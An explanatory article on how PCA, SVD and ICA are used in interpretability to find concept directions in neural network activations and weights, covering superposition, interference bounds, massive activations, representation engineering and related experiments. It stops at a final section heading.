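# Finding concepts with PCA, SVD and ICA when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions

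## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

Principal component analysis (PCA), singular value decomposition (SVD) and independent component analysis (ICA) are classical methods for splitting a table of numbers into a set of directions. In interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, researchers apply them to the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, hoping that some of the directions stand for concepts, such as "this text is in French" or "this surface is striped". Researchers were using these methods this way before the field had its name. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman ran PCA on the internal states of a small recurrent network to follow how they moved as the network processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Work from 1989 applied SVD to counts of which words occur together, and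 later work ran ICA on word vectors (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025, *From superposition to sparse codes*).

PCA, SVD and ICA each return at most as many directions as the network's activation vectors have dimensions, but many researchers believe that networks represent far more concepts than that.

### Activations and the matrix X

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of d numbers called an activation. A language model produces one activation per layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small and public, has d = 768, so it represents the word "bank" as 768 numbers after each of its twelve layers. These numbers also depend on the text before the token, so "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings".

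In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, most of this work uses the residual stream, a running total to which every block of the network adds its output. Barez and colleagues write the activation at a given layer as the input token's vector plus the outputs of all blocks up to that layer.

One activation reveals little, so researchers collect N of them and stack them as the rows of an N × d matrix X. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, cut documents from a public text collection at 1,024 tokens, ran the model over them, and kept the activations at a million randomly chosen token positions. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, that gives a matrix with a million rows and 768 columns. None of the three methods uses the order of the rows, so X can be treated as a cloud of a million points in 768 dimensions. Some papers stack activations as columns instead, which swaps the roles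 of U and V in the formulas below and can easily cause mistakes when copying code.

### The assumption that concepts add

To look for concepts as directions, one has to assume that they are directions. The usual form of the assumption is that each concept i has a fixed direction aᵢ in the space of activations, and that an input containing the concept with strength sᵢ has sᵢ times aᵢ added into its activation. Over n concepts,

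x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ = As.

Here A is the mixing matrix, with d rows and n columns, and its columns aᵢ are the concept directions. The vector s holds the coefficients sᵢ, one per concept. A is the same for every input, while s varies. We observe only x, not A or s. Doubling the length of aᵢ and halving sᵢ leaves x unchanged, so by convention the directions have length one.

Networks contain many nonlinear steps, so it is not obvious that they should behave like this. Klindt and colleagues tested it by generating one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together, and passing all three through a vision model. The sum of the first two activations came close to the third. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two side by side, and over ten further examples the match beat a baseline computed from the single-object pictures (p < 10⁻⁵). Adding the raw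 pixels gave no such match (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network and not from the images. If additivity holds generally, "pink ball" minus "ball" should give roughly the same vector as "pink elephant" minus "elephant", and that vector is the direction for "pink".

About ten pairs of pictures are weak evidence for a claim about all concepts. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they suit only some. They count successful linear readouts and successful steering along single directions as evidence for the weak version. They cite concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces, and computations that rely on nonlinear codes, as evidence against the strong version. They call the hypothesis a useful approximation. A concept that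 a network stores on a curved surface has no single column in A, so PCA and ICA, which return directions, can at best return several that together span it. Barez and colleagues also define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and allow for concepts that people have no word for, so a direction without an obvious label may still be a true column of A.

### What SVD, PCA and ICA compute

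The SVD factors any matrix into three:

X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, each of length one. Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values, which are never negative and run from largest to smallest. U has one row per activation, and row i of UΣ gives the coefficients of activation i on the directions in V. So the SVD writes every activation as a weighted sum of the same d directions, which has the form x = As with the added constraint that the directions are perpendicular. The first column of V is the direction along which the rows of X have the largest sum of squared components, and each later column maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to the earlier columns. Keeping only the first k columns gives the closest approximation to X, in squared error, that any k directions can give.

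PCA is the SVD of centred data, meaning X with each column's mean subtracted. Each squared singular value divided by N is then the variance of the data along the corresponding direction. Without centring, the first direction is often close to that of the average activation.

ICA first centres the data and rescales them to have equal variance in all directions. It then looks for the directions along which the data are least like a Gaussian bell curve. This should help find concepts present in few inputs, because their coefficients are usually near zero and occasionally large, which is far from a Gaussian distribution.

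Researchers tend to try these methods first for practical reasons. None of them needs labelled examples. The SVD has an exact solution, and the only setting to choose is how many directions to keep. ICA adds a few choices, mainly the measure of non-Gaussianity and a rule for when to stop. The bigger attraction is that these methods can use far less data, storage and compute than the standard alternative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned set of directions. A decomposition might need only a million activations and one matrix routine. Liu and Han show what SAEs can require using Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over a fifth of the compute used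 to train GPT-3, though a single layer would need less.

With a full set of d directions, one can also recover the activation exactly from its coefficients. The SVD guarantees this, but for ICA it depends on whether the fit converges with all d components. Liu and Han halved the number of components whenever ICA failed to converge on a layer, and some layers converged only with fewer than d, which leaves out part of each activation. They also scaled every activation to length one beforehand, so even a full set of components recovers only the original activation's direction, not its size.

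### Complete, overcomplete and polysemantic

If the number of concepts n is at most d (the complete case), the concept directions can all be linearly independent. If they are, anyone who knows A can recover s from x by solving linear equations, so the only remaining problem is finding A. If n > d, the directions are overcomplete. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a dictionary (a set of directions from which each activation is built) is overcomplete if it has more directions than each direction has dimensions.

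In the overcomplete case, knowing A exactly is not enough to recover the concepts' strengths. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart, that sum to zero. An input with all three concepts equally active therefore has the same activation as an input with none, and no procedure can distinguish the two using the activation alone. The strengths can be recovered if only one concept is active at a time and strengths are never negative. If the first concept has strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and replacing the negative values with zero gives the exact strengths. Recovery in the overcomplete case depends on sparsity, the assumption that any given input contains only a few of the possible concepts.

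Sparsity helps only if the method for recovering the concepts can exploit it. Shi and colleagues also put two concepts into a single dimension, with x = s₁ − s₂, where each coefficient is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Reading a positive x as the first concept and a negative x as the second gives an error only when both are active. At p = 0.01, this rule accounts for about 99% of the variance of each coefficient. The best linear estimate accounts for only 50%, however rare the concepts are. PCA and ICA read out coefficients linearly, so the 50% limit applies to them.

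When a network linearly represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, researchers say that the concepts are in superposition. Small networks trained on artificial data learn to represent concepts this way, but Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Paul Smolensky used the word in an older, weaker sense in 1990, to mean that the vector for "A and B" is the vector for A plus the vector for B, which is possible with any number of concepts.

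People most often cite polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as evidence for superposition. These neurons are very common, and superposition makes them unavoidable, but they can also occur without it. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation. Suppose a network represents two concepts in two dimensions, along perpendicular directions that lie at 45° to the neuron axes. The first neuron then carries about 0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂ and responds to both concepts, as does the second. Shi and colleagues note that rotating back restores one concept per neuron. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect each neuron to match one concept, since no operation there singles out the neuron axes. In the hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect concepts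 to line up with neurons. Even there, polysemantic neurons can arise when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, according to a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that Barez and colleagues cite.

This distinction determines whether the classical methods could work. ICA is designed to recover a complete set of directions that has been rotated, but it returns too few directions to recover all of an overcomplete set.

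### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. If they may lean a little, far more fit. The usual measure of the lean between two directions of length one is their inner product, here called the overlap, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. It matters because of what happens when someone reads a concept by projecting the activation onto its direction:

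aᵢ·x = sᵢ + (the sum, over every other active concept j, of sⱼ times the overlap of aᵢ and aⱼ).

The sum is interference, a false signal from whatever else the input contains.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument to show how many directions fit in d dimensions with little overlap. A separate coin toss sets each of a direction's d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so it is usually small, and the chance that its size exceeds a limit μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs among n directions gives less than n²·exp(−dμ²/2). If n is below exp(dμ²/4), this total is less than one, so some outcome of the coin tosses keeps every pair within the limit.

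For d = 768 and μ = 0.25, the formula allows about 160,000 directions. Doubling d squares the count, to about 26 billion. The count is just as sensitive to the overlap limit μ. At μ = 0.1 and d = 768, the formula guarantees only six directions, fewer than the 768 perpendicular ones that always fit. So at a width of 768, the claim that exponentially many directions fit holds only if overlaps of about 0.2 are acceptable.

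There is also a floor. The Welch bound, from 1974, states that among n directions of length one in d dimensions, with n > d, some pair has an overlap of size at least

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

The proof uses the n × n matrix of pairwise overlaps, G = AᵀA. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when these d eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least n²/d. It also equals the sum of the squared entries of G. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest is at least as big as the average.

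For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, which the 120° arrangement meets exactly. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions it is about 0.035. The coin-tossing argument guarantees that some arrangement of that many directions has no overlap above about 0.23, so the smallest achievable maximum overlap lies between about 0.035 and 0.23. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that the bound doesn't determine which pair overlaps or how much the overlap harms performance on a particular task. A large overlap does no harm if the two concepts never occur together.

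An overlap of 0.035 is negligible when only one other concept is active, but interference can add up when many are. If twenty others are active at strength one, each with that overlap, the interference is typically around 0.16 when their contributions have random signs. When the contributions all have the same sign, it is 0.7, nearly as large as the signal. Garg and colleagues find that, with k concepts active at once, a linear readout of all of them needs a width that grows roughly with k², while a nonlinear procedure that exploits sparsity needs a width that grows roughly with k. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts. The number of concepts active at once therefore limits a layer much more than the total number it can represent.

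### Reading directions and writing directions

The column aᵢ is the writing direction, along which the strength sᵢ of concept i enters the activation x. The reading direction bᵢ is the vector whose dot product with x gives an estimate of sᵢ. Projecting x onto aᵢ uses the writing direction for reading too, but another vector often gives a better estimate.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference between reading and writing directions with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the writing direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so that an activation containing both is s_cat·(1, 0) + s_happy·(0.6, 0.8). Projecting this activation onto the writing direction of "cat" gives s_cat + 0.6·s_happy, so "happy" badly distorts the measurement of "cat". Reading with (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly s_cat, because that vector is perpendicular to the writing direction of "happy". A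 good reading direction has to be perpendicular to the *other* concepts' writing directions, even if it then differs from its own concept's writing direction.

A concept's reading and writing directions can differ almost completely. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular directions, then add one large shared vector to every writing direction and a different shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading direction. The shared vectors add almost nothing to the dot product of a reading direction and a writing direction, so the readout still works. If each shared vector is three times as long as a concept's own part, a concept's reading and writing directions have a cosine of only about 0.1, while any two writing directions have a cosine of about 0.9. This construction is theoretical and doesn't show whether trained networks do anything similar. If reading and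 writing vectors must all have length close to one, a concept's two directions nearly coincide.

In the complete case, where n = d and the columns of A are independent, the reading directions are the rows of the inverse of A and the readout is exact. In the overcomplete case, no choice of reading directions gives an exact readout for every s. An exact readout would require the matrix of products bᵢ·aⱼ to be the n × n identity, which has rank n, but vectors in d dimensions can only produce a matrix of rank at most d. Better reading directions can reduce interference or shift it between concepts, but they can't eliminate it.

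PCA uses the same direction for reading and writing because its directions are perpendicular. In ICA, the two can differ. Liu and Han keep two matrices for every fit, a reading map that turns activations into coefficients and a writing map, its pseudoinverse, that turns coefficients back into activations. They use the reading map to find the inputs on which a component is strong, and the writing map to compare components with SAE directions and to edit activations. Editing with a reading direction instead can change other concepts too. In the example above, adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) to make an activation more "cat" raises the "cat" coefficient by 1.56 but also lowers the "happy" coefficient by 0.94.

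## Choosing what to decompose: activations, differences or weights

The rows of a matrix determine which concepts PCA or ICA can find in it. Both methods centre the data first, and subtracting the average row from x = As leaves

x − x̄ = A(s − s̄),

where x̄ and s̄ are the averages of the activations and of the coefficients over all rows. A concept with the same strength in every row has sᵢ − s̄ᵢ = 0 throughout, so it disappears. A matrix of activations from French text alone can't reveal a direction for "French text", however clearly the network represents it.

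The principal components depend only on the data's covariance matrix, which equals A·Cov(s)·Aᵀ. Training fixes A, but the choice of inputs determines Cov(s), which describes how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. PCA on the same layer of the same network can therefore give different components when the inputs are different.

PCA returns at most N − 1 or d components, whichever is smaller, because N rows span at most N − 1 dimensions after centring.

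| Matrix | One row is | Most components possible | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from general data | a token or an image | d | surveying a layer with no particular concept in mind |
| Differences between paired prompts | a pair | pairs − 1, or d if smaller | finding the direction of one concept chosen in advance |
| Averages | a persona or class | groups − 1, or d if smaller | comparing properties that last for a whole response |
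| Weights | part of the network itself, with no data | the rank of the matrix | studying what one attention head or layer reads and writes |

### Activations from general text or images

To survey a language model's layer, researchers usually pick text similar to the model's training data. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, ran PCA on GPT-2 Small with 51 million tokens of web text, about fifty times as many as Liu and Han used for ICA. A million tokens should be enough for the leading components, since the covariance matrix of a 768-dimensional layer has only about 295,000 distinct entries. Rare concepts are harder to find. A concept that occurs in one token in 100,000 is active in about ten of a million rows. If its strength is 1 when active, it adds a variance of about 0.00001 along its direction, and PCA ranks it far below any common concept.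 With more tokens, researchers could measure that variance more accurately, but to raise it they would have to choose text in which the concept is more frequent.

Tokens from the same document also share much of their context, so sampling a few positions from each of many documents is better than sampling every position from a few documents. Padding tokens, which only fill short texts up to a fixed length, should be left out.

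Even with good sampling, the leading components can be uninteresting. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the first four directions in the middle of GPT-2 Small tracked the token's position in the text, and that position explained about 97% of the variance along those directions. The first direction marked whether the token was the first in the text, the second grew steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell like sine waves. (They plotted these for a refinement of PCA described below, and report very similar results for PCA itself.) Someone interested in meaning could remove most of this variation before the decomposition by subtracting the average activation at each position instead of one overall average.

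With images, a row can be the activation for a whole picture or for one patch of it. Even a narrow set of pictures can yield components that are hard to interpret. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) used PCA as a baseline for explaining how an image generator represents four concepts. For each concept, it removed the top five components one at a time and regenerated the pictures. Most removals produced no coherent change in meaning across the test images.

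### How a few tokens can take over the first component

In many language models, a few tokens have far larger activations than the rest, and most of the excess is in a few of the d coordinates. Researchers call these massive activations. They often occur on the first token of a text and depend little on what the text says. Early feed-forward layers produce them, which creates attention sinks, tokens that receive attention from other tokens regardless of content.

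PCA is very sensitive to outlying activations because variance grows with the square of distance from the mean. Suppose that ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, spread over all dimensions, and that the first token of every 1,024-token text is shifted by 100 along one fixed direction. The shift adds a variance of about 100²/1,024 ≈ 9.8 along that direction. It then accounts for about 91% of the total variance, although it affects only one token in 1,024, and the first component points almost exactly along it.

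In trained models, the first component can account for an even larger share of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran ten language models on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the first component's share of the variance in a middle layer. The share was 70% in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

This makes the usual percentages of variance misleading. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance, but in GPT-2 that rule keeps only the first component, which carries almost no information about the text. A component with only 0.3% of GPT-2's total variance holds a tenth of the variance outside the first component. Reconstruction scores have the same problem. One of Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed a third of the variance outside the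 first component.

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of every text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% because massive activations also occur at other positions. It therefore helps to plot the lengths of the remaining activations and recheck the first component's share.

Another option is to project the first component out of every activation, as Delisle and Tan did before training SAEs. This changes little for PCA, since the remaining components keep their directions and move up one place. They are all still perpendicular to the direction of the massive activations, so none can fully match a concept direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Dropping the tokens with massive activations and running PCA again avoids this restriction.

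### Centring and rescaling

The average that PCA subtracts has to be kept, because new activations need the same treatment before anyone reads coefficients from them. To rebuild an activation from its first k components, one adds the average back:

x̂ = x̄ + VₖVₖᵀ(x − x̄),

where Vₖ holds the first k components as columns. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes a use of this formula. The researchers rebuilt a vision model's activations with k between 1 and 50 and checked how well the distances between them matched human judgements of similarity. They fitted PCA to the same images on which they reported the results, so the components describe that image set and might differ on another.

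Rescaling changes the answer more than centring does. There are several ways to do it:

- **Scaling each activation to length one**, as Liu and Han did before ICA, gives every token a similar influence and so tames massive activations, at the cost of losing the lengths.
- **Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation** is common in statistics, where the columns might be heights and incomes in different units. The axes of the residual stream have no such meaning, so this step makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. It does weaken massive activations, because they occupy few coordinates.
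- **Whitening** gives every direction a variance of one. PCA then has nothing left to rank, so whitening only makes sense as preparation for another method, such as ICA.

### Differences between paired prompts

If a researcher already has a concept in mind, general text is a wasteful way to find it. A pair of prompts that differ only in that concept gives a much cleaner signal. For activations x⁺ and x⁻ from such a pair,

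x⁺ − x⁻ = A(s⁺ − s⁻),

and every concept that is equally strong in both prompts cancels. If only concept i differs, the difference is a multiple of its direction aᵢ.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made this approach popular. For a concept such as truthfulness, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Put each example into a template that asks about the concept. For truthfulness, the template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" and ends just before the model would state the amount.
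2. Run the model and keep the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
3. Group the examples into pairs, typically between 5 and 128 of them, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and scale each difference to length one.
4. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first component, which they call the reading vector.
5. Choose the vector's sign with a few labelled examples, since PCA can't tell "more truthful" from "less truthful".

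The dot product of a new activation with the reading vector then gives a score for the concept. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* still describes PCA on differences as a basic technique of the field, alongside classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The order of subtraction affects what PCA finds. If every row is "honest minus dishonest", and so equals the honesty direction plus some noise, the average row is the honesty direction. Centring subtracts this average, so PCA returns the main direction of the noise. When Zou and colleagues study behaviours such as honesty, they avoid this by flipping the sign of every other difference. Half the rows then point the opposite way, so the average is close to zero and the variance along the honesty direction is large. If the pairs are consistently ordered, one can also skip PCA and use the average difference.

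Zou and colleagues often pair examples at random, without labels, and report that this works well enough. The subtraction probably contributes little in that case, because the difference between two independently drawn activations has exactly twice the covariance of a single activation. Its principal components are therefore the same as those of the original activations, apart from sampling noise and the effect of scaling the differences. With random pairs, the template and the choice of examples have to make the target concept the largest source of variation. Matched pairs help because they cancel other sources, which fits Zou and colleagues' report of better results when the prompts in a pair were alike except for the target concept.

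Zou and colleagues tested reading vectors for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, using three sizes of the language model LLaMA-2-Chat. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability scored 32.3% on average, and asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words scored 47.2%. Reading vectors from three different sets of examples averaged 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the verbal ratings scored 50.3%, slightly above one of the three reading vectors. Zou and colleagues used a small labelled set to choose the sign of the vectors and the best layer.

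A good score means that the reading vector correlates with the concept, as Zou and colleagues point out, but not that the network uses that direction. The prompts may also differ in more than the researcher intended. For honesty, Zou and colleagues tell the model to pretend to be "an honest person" in one prompt and "a dishonest person" in the other, so the prompts differ in wording as well as in the requested behaviour. If several concepts always change together, PCA returns a mixture of their directions, and adding more pairs of the same kind can't separate them.

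### Averages per persona or class

Some properties, such as the character a model is playing, last for a whole response, and the average activation over the response's tokens captures these better than the activation at any single token. Averaging preserves the additive model, because the average of As is A times the average of s. A concept that comes and goes from token to token, such as "this token is a comma", has a similar average in every long response, so centring removes most of it. The remainder is close to Gaussian, as sums of many small contributions tend to be, so ICA is unlikely to recover such concepts from averages.

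In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used averages to study how three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent characters. With a language model's help, they wrote a list of 275 roles, including "consultant", "jester" and "leviathan", and five instructions for playing each one. Each chat model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded those that didn't play it at all.

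They then averaged the middle layer's activations over all tokens of each role's remaining responses, with separate averages for responses that played the role fully and those that played it partly. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They subtracted the mean role vector and ran PCA.

The first component had a similar meaning in all three models. Roles close to a helpful assistant, such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant", were at one end, and dramatic or fantastical ones, such as "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan", were at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between any two of the models. Lu and colleagues also projected each model's average activation in its default persona onto the components. It lay 3% of the way in from the edge of the roles' range on the first component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine. They concluded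 that the first component roughly measures how close the model is to its default Assistant character.

Later components were less similar across the models. The second seemed to run from collective beings ("swarm", "hive") to individuals in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. The third components of Qwen and Llama had a correlation of only 0.56, and both were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's.

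Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among role vectors. This doesn't measure the complexity of the layer, because PCA on at most 463 rows can return at most 462 components, while these models' activations have thousands of dimensions, and averaging over so many responses had already removed most other variation. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. The components also depend on the list of roles. It ranges from office jobs to sea monsters, so distance from an office-like assistant was likely to be a large source of variation. A list of only professions could have produced a different first component.

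For most of their later experiments, Lu and colleagues used a vector they called the Assistant Axis instead of the first component. They defined it as the default persona's average activation minus the average of the fully played roles. In the middle layer of each model, this vector had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component, and it worked equally well for changing the models' behaviour. They recommend it for other models because the first component isn't guaranteed to be about the Assistant. PCA helped them discover that this contrast mattered, but once they knew which contrast they wanted, subtracting two averages was a more reliable way to measure it.

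### Weight matrices

Activations depend on the chosen inputs, but a network's weights are the same for every input. Decomposing the weights shows what a part of the network can read and write, even if a given dataset never makes it do so.

An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, has two such matrices. Let xᵢ be the activation of token i, written as a row and taken after the normalization step that comes before the head. Leaving out constant terms, the head computes how strongly token i attends to token j from the score

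xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ,

where W_Q and W_K are matrices with d rows and far fewer columns. The SVD of their product W_QK = W_QW_Kᵀ has singular values σₖ, left singular vectors uₖ and right singular vectors vₖ. The score becomes

σ₁(xᵢ·u₁)(xⱼ·v₁) + σ₂(xᵢ·u₂)(xⱼ·v₂) + …

Each left vector is a direction the head reads from the attending token, and the matching right vector is a direction it reads from the token being attended to. If u₁ responded to verbs and v₁ to names, the first term would make verbs attend to names.

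The second matrix, W_OV, determines what the head then adds to the residual stream. If z is the average of the attended tokens' activations, weighted by attention, the head adds

σ₁(z·u₁)v₁ + σ₂(z·u₂)v₂ + …,

where σₖ, uₖ and vₖ now come from the SVD of W_OV. Here the left vectors are reading directions and the right vectors are writing directions. As with X, storing activations as columns swaps left and right.

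Decomposing the products is better than decomposing W_Q or W_K alone, because multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and adjusting W_K to compensate changes the singular vectors of both but leaves every attention score unchanged.

The product's rank also limits how many directions the SVD can give. In GPT-2 Small, W_Q and W_K have 64 columns each, so W_QK is a 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of at most 64, and its SVD gives at most 64 pairs of directions with nonzero singular values. The same limit applies to W_OV, or 65 if one includes its constant terms. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so together they can write to the 768-dimensional residual stream in over 9,000 directions. Within one head, though, the SVD makes the directions perpendicular even if the head's functions don't correspond to perpendicular directions.

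Beren Millidge and Sid Black drew attention to this approach in their November 2022 post *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*. In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi tested which singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for particular tasks. They decomposed the matrices of every attention head and feed-forward layer and gave each direction a mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained these values to turn off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. For W_OV and the feed-forward matrices, turning off a direction replaced its signal with the signal from an altered prompt that had a different correct answer.

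They used three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the pronoun task, it predicts "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Directions turned off | Same top prediction as the full model | Accuracy, reduced / full model |
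|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 33% | not reported |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 86% | 75% / 77% |

The results for pronouns are impressive, but in the greater-than task the top prediction changed two times out of three. Many years are correct answers in that task, so a changed prediction may still be right, but changes this frequent mean the reduced model isn't a close copy of the original.

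Some directions were interpretable. In head 6 of layer 9, which earlier work linked to copying names, the seventh direction of W_QK gave names an average score of +3.5 and action words such as "went" an average of −4.4. The first direction mostly picked out the first token of the text, as did leading directions in several other heads.

The size of a singular value was a poor guide to how important its direction was. Ahmad and colleagues found that their selected directions reproduced the model's behaviour much better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values. One direction in layer 11 had a singular value of 22, more than twice that of the other pronoun directions they listed, and writing along it promoted words such as "herself" and "her". But its coefficient was almost the same for prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774), so the direction couldn't help to choose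 a pronoun, and its trained weight was nearly zero. A direction in layer 10 with a singular value of 9 had coefficients of −0.27 and +0.65, and training kept it. Activations are needed to check whether inputs vary along a direction in practice, because the weights only show how strongly a head would respond to it.

To test whether the pronoun directions affect predictions, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the coefficients of these directions with the averages for the opposite gender. This switched 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the size of the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five switched every prediction in both directions. The directions therefore influence the choice of pronoun, but having to amplify the change suggests that they aren't the only influence on "she". The evidence comes from one small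 model, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match separate functions.

### Combining activations with gradients

PCA on activations finds directions that vary, including ones that later layers ignore. The SVD of weights finds directions that a part of the network could use, including ones that never vary. Bushnaq and colleagues designed the Local Interaction Basis (LIB) to find directions that both vary and affect the next layer. It involves two decompositions:

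1. Run PCA on a layer's activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
2. For every input, compute the gradients of the next layer's directions with respect to this layer's. Stack all these gradients as rows and take the SVD. Rotate the activations to line up with the right singular vectors, drop directions with singular values near zero, and scale the others by their singular values.

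LIB starts at the last layer and works backwards, because each layer's gradients are computed using the directions already found in the next layer. Whitening in step 1 removes differences in variance, so that step 2 ranks directions by their effect. Like PCA, LIB returns at most d directions per layer.

LIB had some success on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, a task whose solution researchers already understood in terms of sine waves of different frequencies. In the middle layer, PCA returned about 14 directions with no apparent effect on the output across the five networks, while LIB returned 3. However, LIB's directions were not consistently better than PCA's at isolating a single frequency.

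The clearest success came from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. In each layer, LIB found one direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. In the final layer, this direction alone ranked a random animal and a random vehicle in the correct order about 93% of the time, compared with about 95% for the model's full output. When Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's coefficient along the direction to the average for its correct group, animal or vehicle, the classifier's accuracy over all ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

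LIB failed at its main purpose on language models. In GPT-2 Small, its directions were no easier to interpret than those of PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues had also hoped that each direction would affect only a few directions in the next layer, but LIB's advantage over PCA on this measure was small and noisy. With either method, they could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between layers before the model's prediction error rose by a set amount.

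They suspect that the underlying assumption was wrong, and that language models represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Superposition would explain why LIB worked on small networks and not on language models, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A shortage of data may also have contributed. They computed gradients on only 500 sequences of text for GPT-2 Small, which took around 24 hours of GPU time. They used 50,000 sequences for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, and there LIB did consistently need fewer connections than PCA in the attention and feed-forward layers. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data because they judged that even a similar improvement would leave too many connections to interpret.

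## Finding directions of largest variance with PCA

Once a researcher has a matrix X with one activation per row, PCA takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation x̄ from every row.
2. Compute the d × d covariance matrix C, which is the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over all N activations, with each x written as a column.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv for some number λ. Scale them to length one and sort them by λ, largest first. These are the components v₁, v₂, …, v_d.
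4. Project each activation onto the components. Its coefficient on component k is vₖ·(x − x̄).

The SVD of the centred matrix gives the same components, but the covariance needs much less memory. A million activations from GPT-2 Small take about 3 gigabytes, while the covariance matrix takes about 5 megabytes even in double precision. A program can add up x and xxᵀ batch by batch, discard each batch after adding it, and compute C at the end as the average of xxᵀ minus x̄x̄ᵀ. Double precision matters because massive activations make both terms large, and rounding errors can exceed the small differences between them.

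The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. At the maximum, Cv = λv, so the variance is vᵀ(λv) = λ, which is why step 3 sorts by λ. The same directions also reconstruct the activations most closely. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a centred activation is its squared projection onto v plus its squared distance from the line along v. The lengths are fixed, so the line that captures the most variance leaves the smallest squared error.

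The sign of each component is arbitrary, but one can often choose it without labelled examples. If a concept is usually absent but sometimes strong, its coefficients have a long tail on one side, so it helps to choose the sign that makes this tail positive.

### When the components are the concepts

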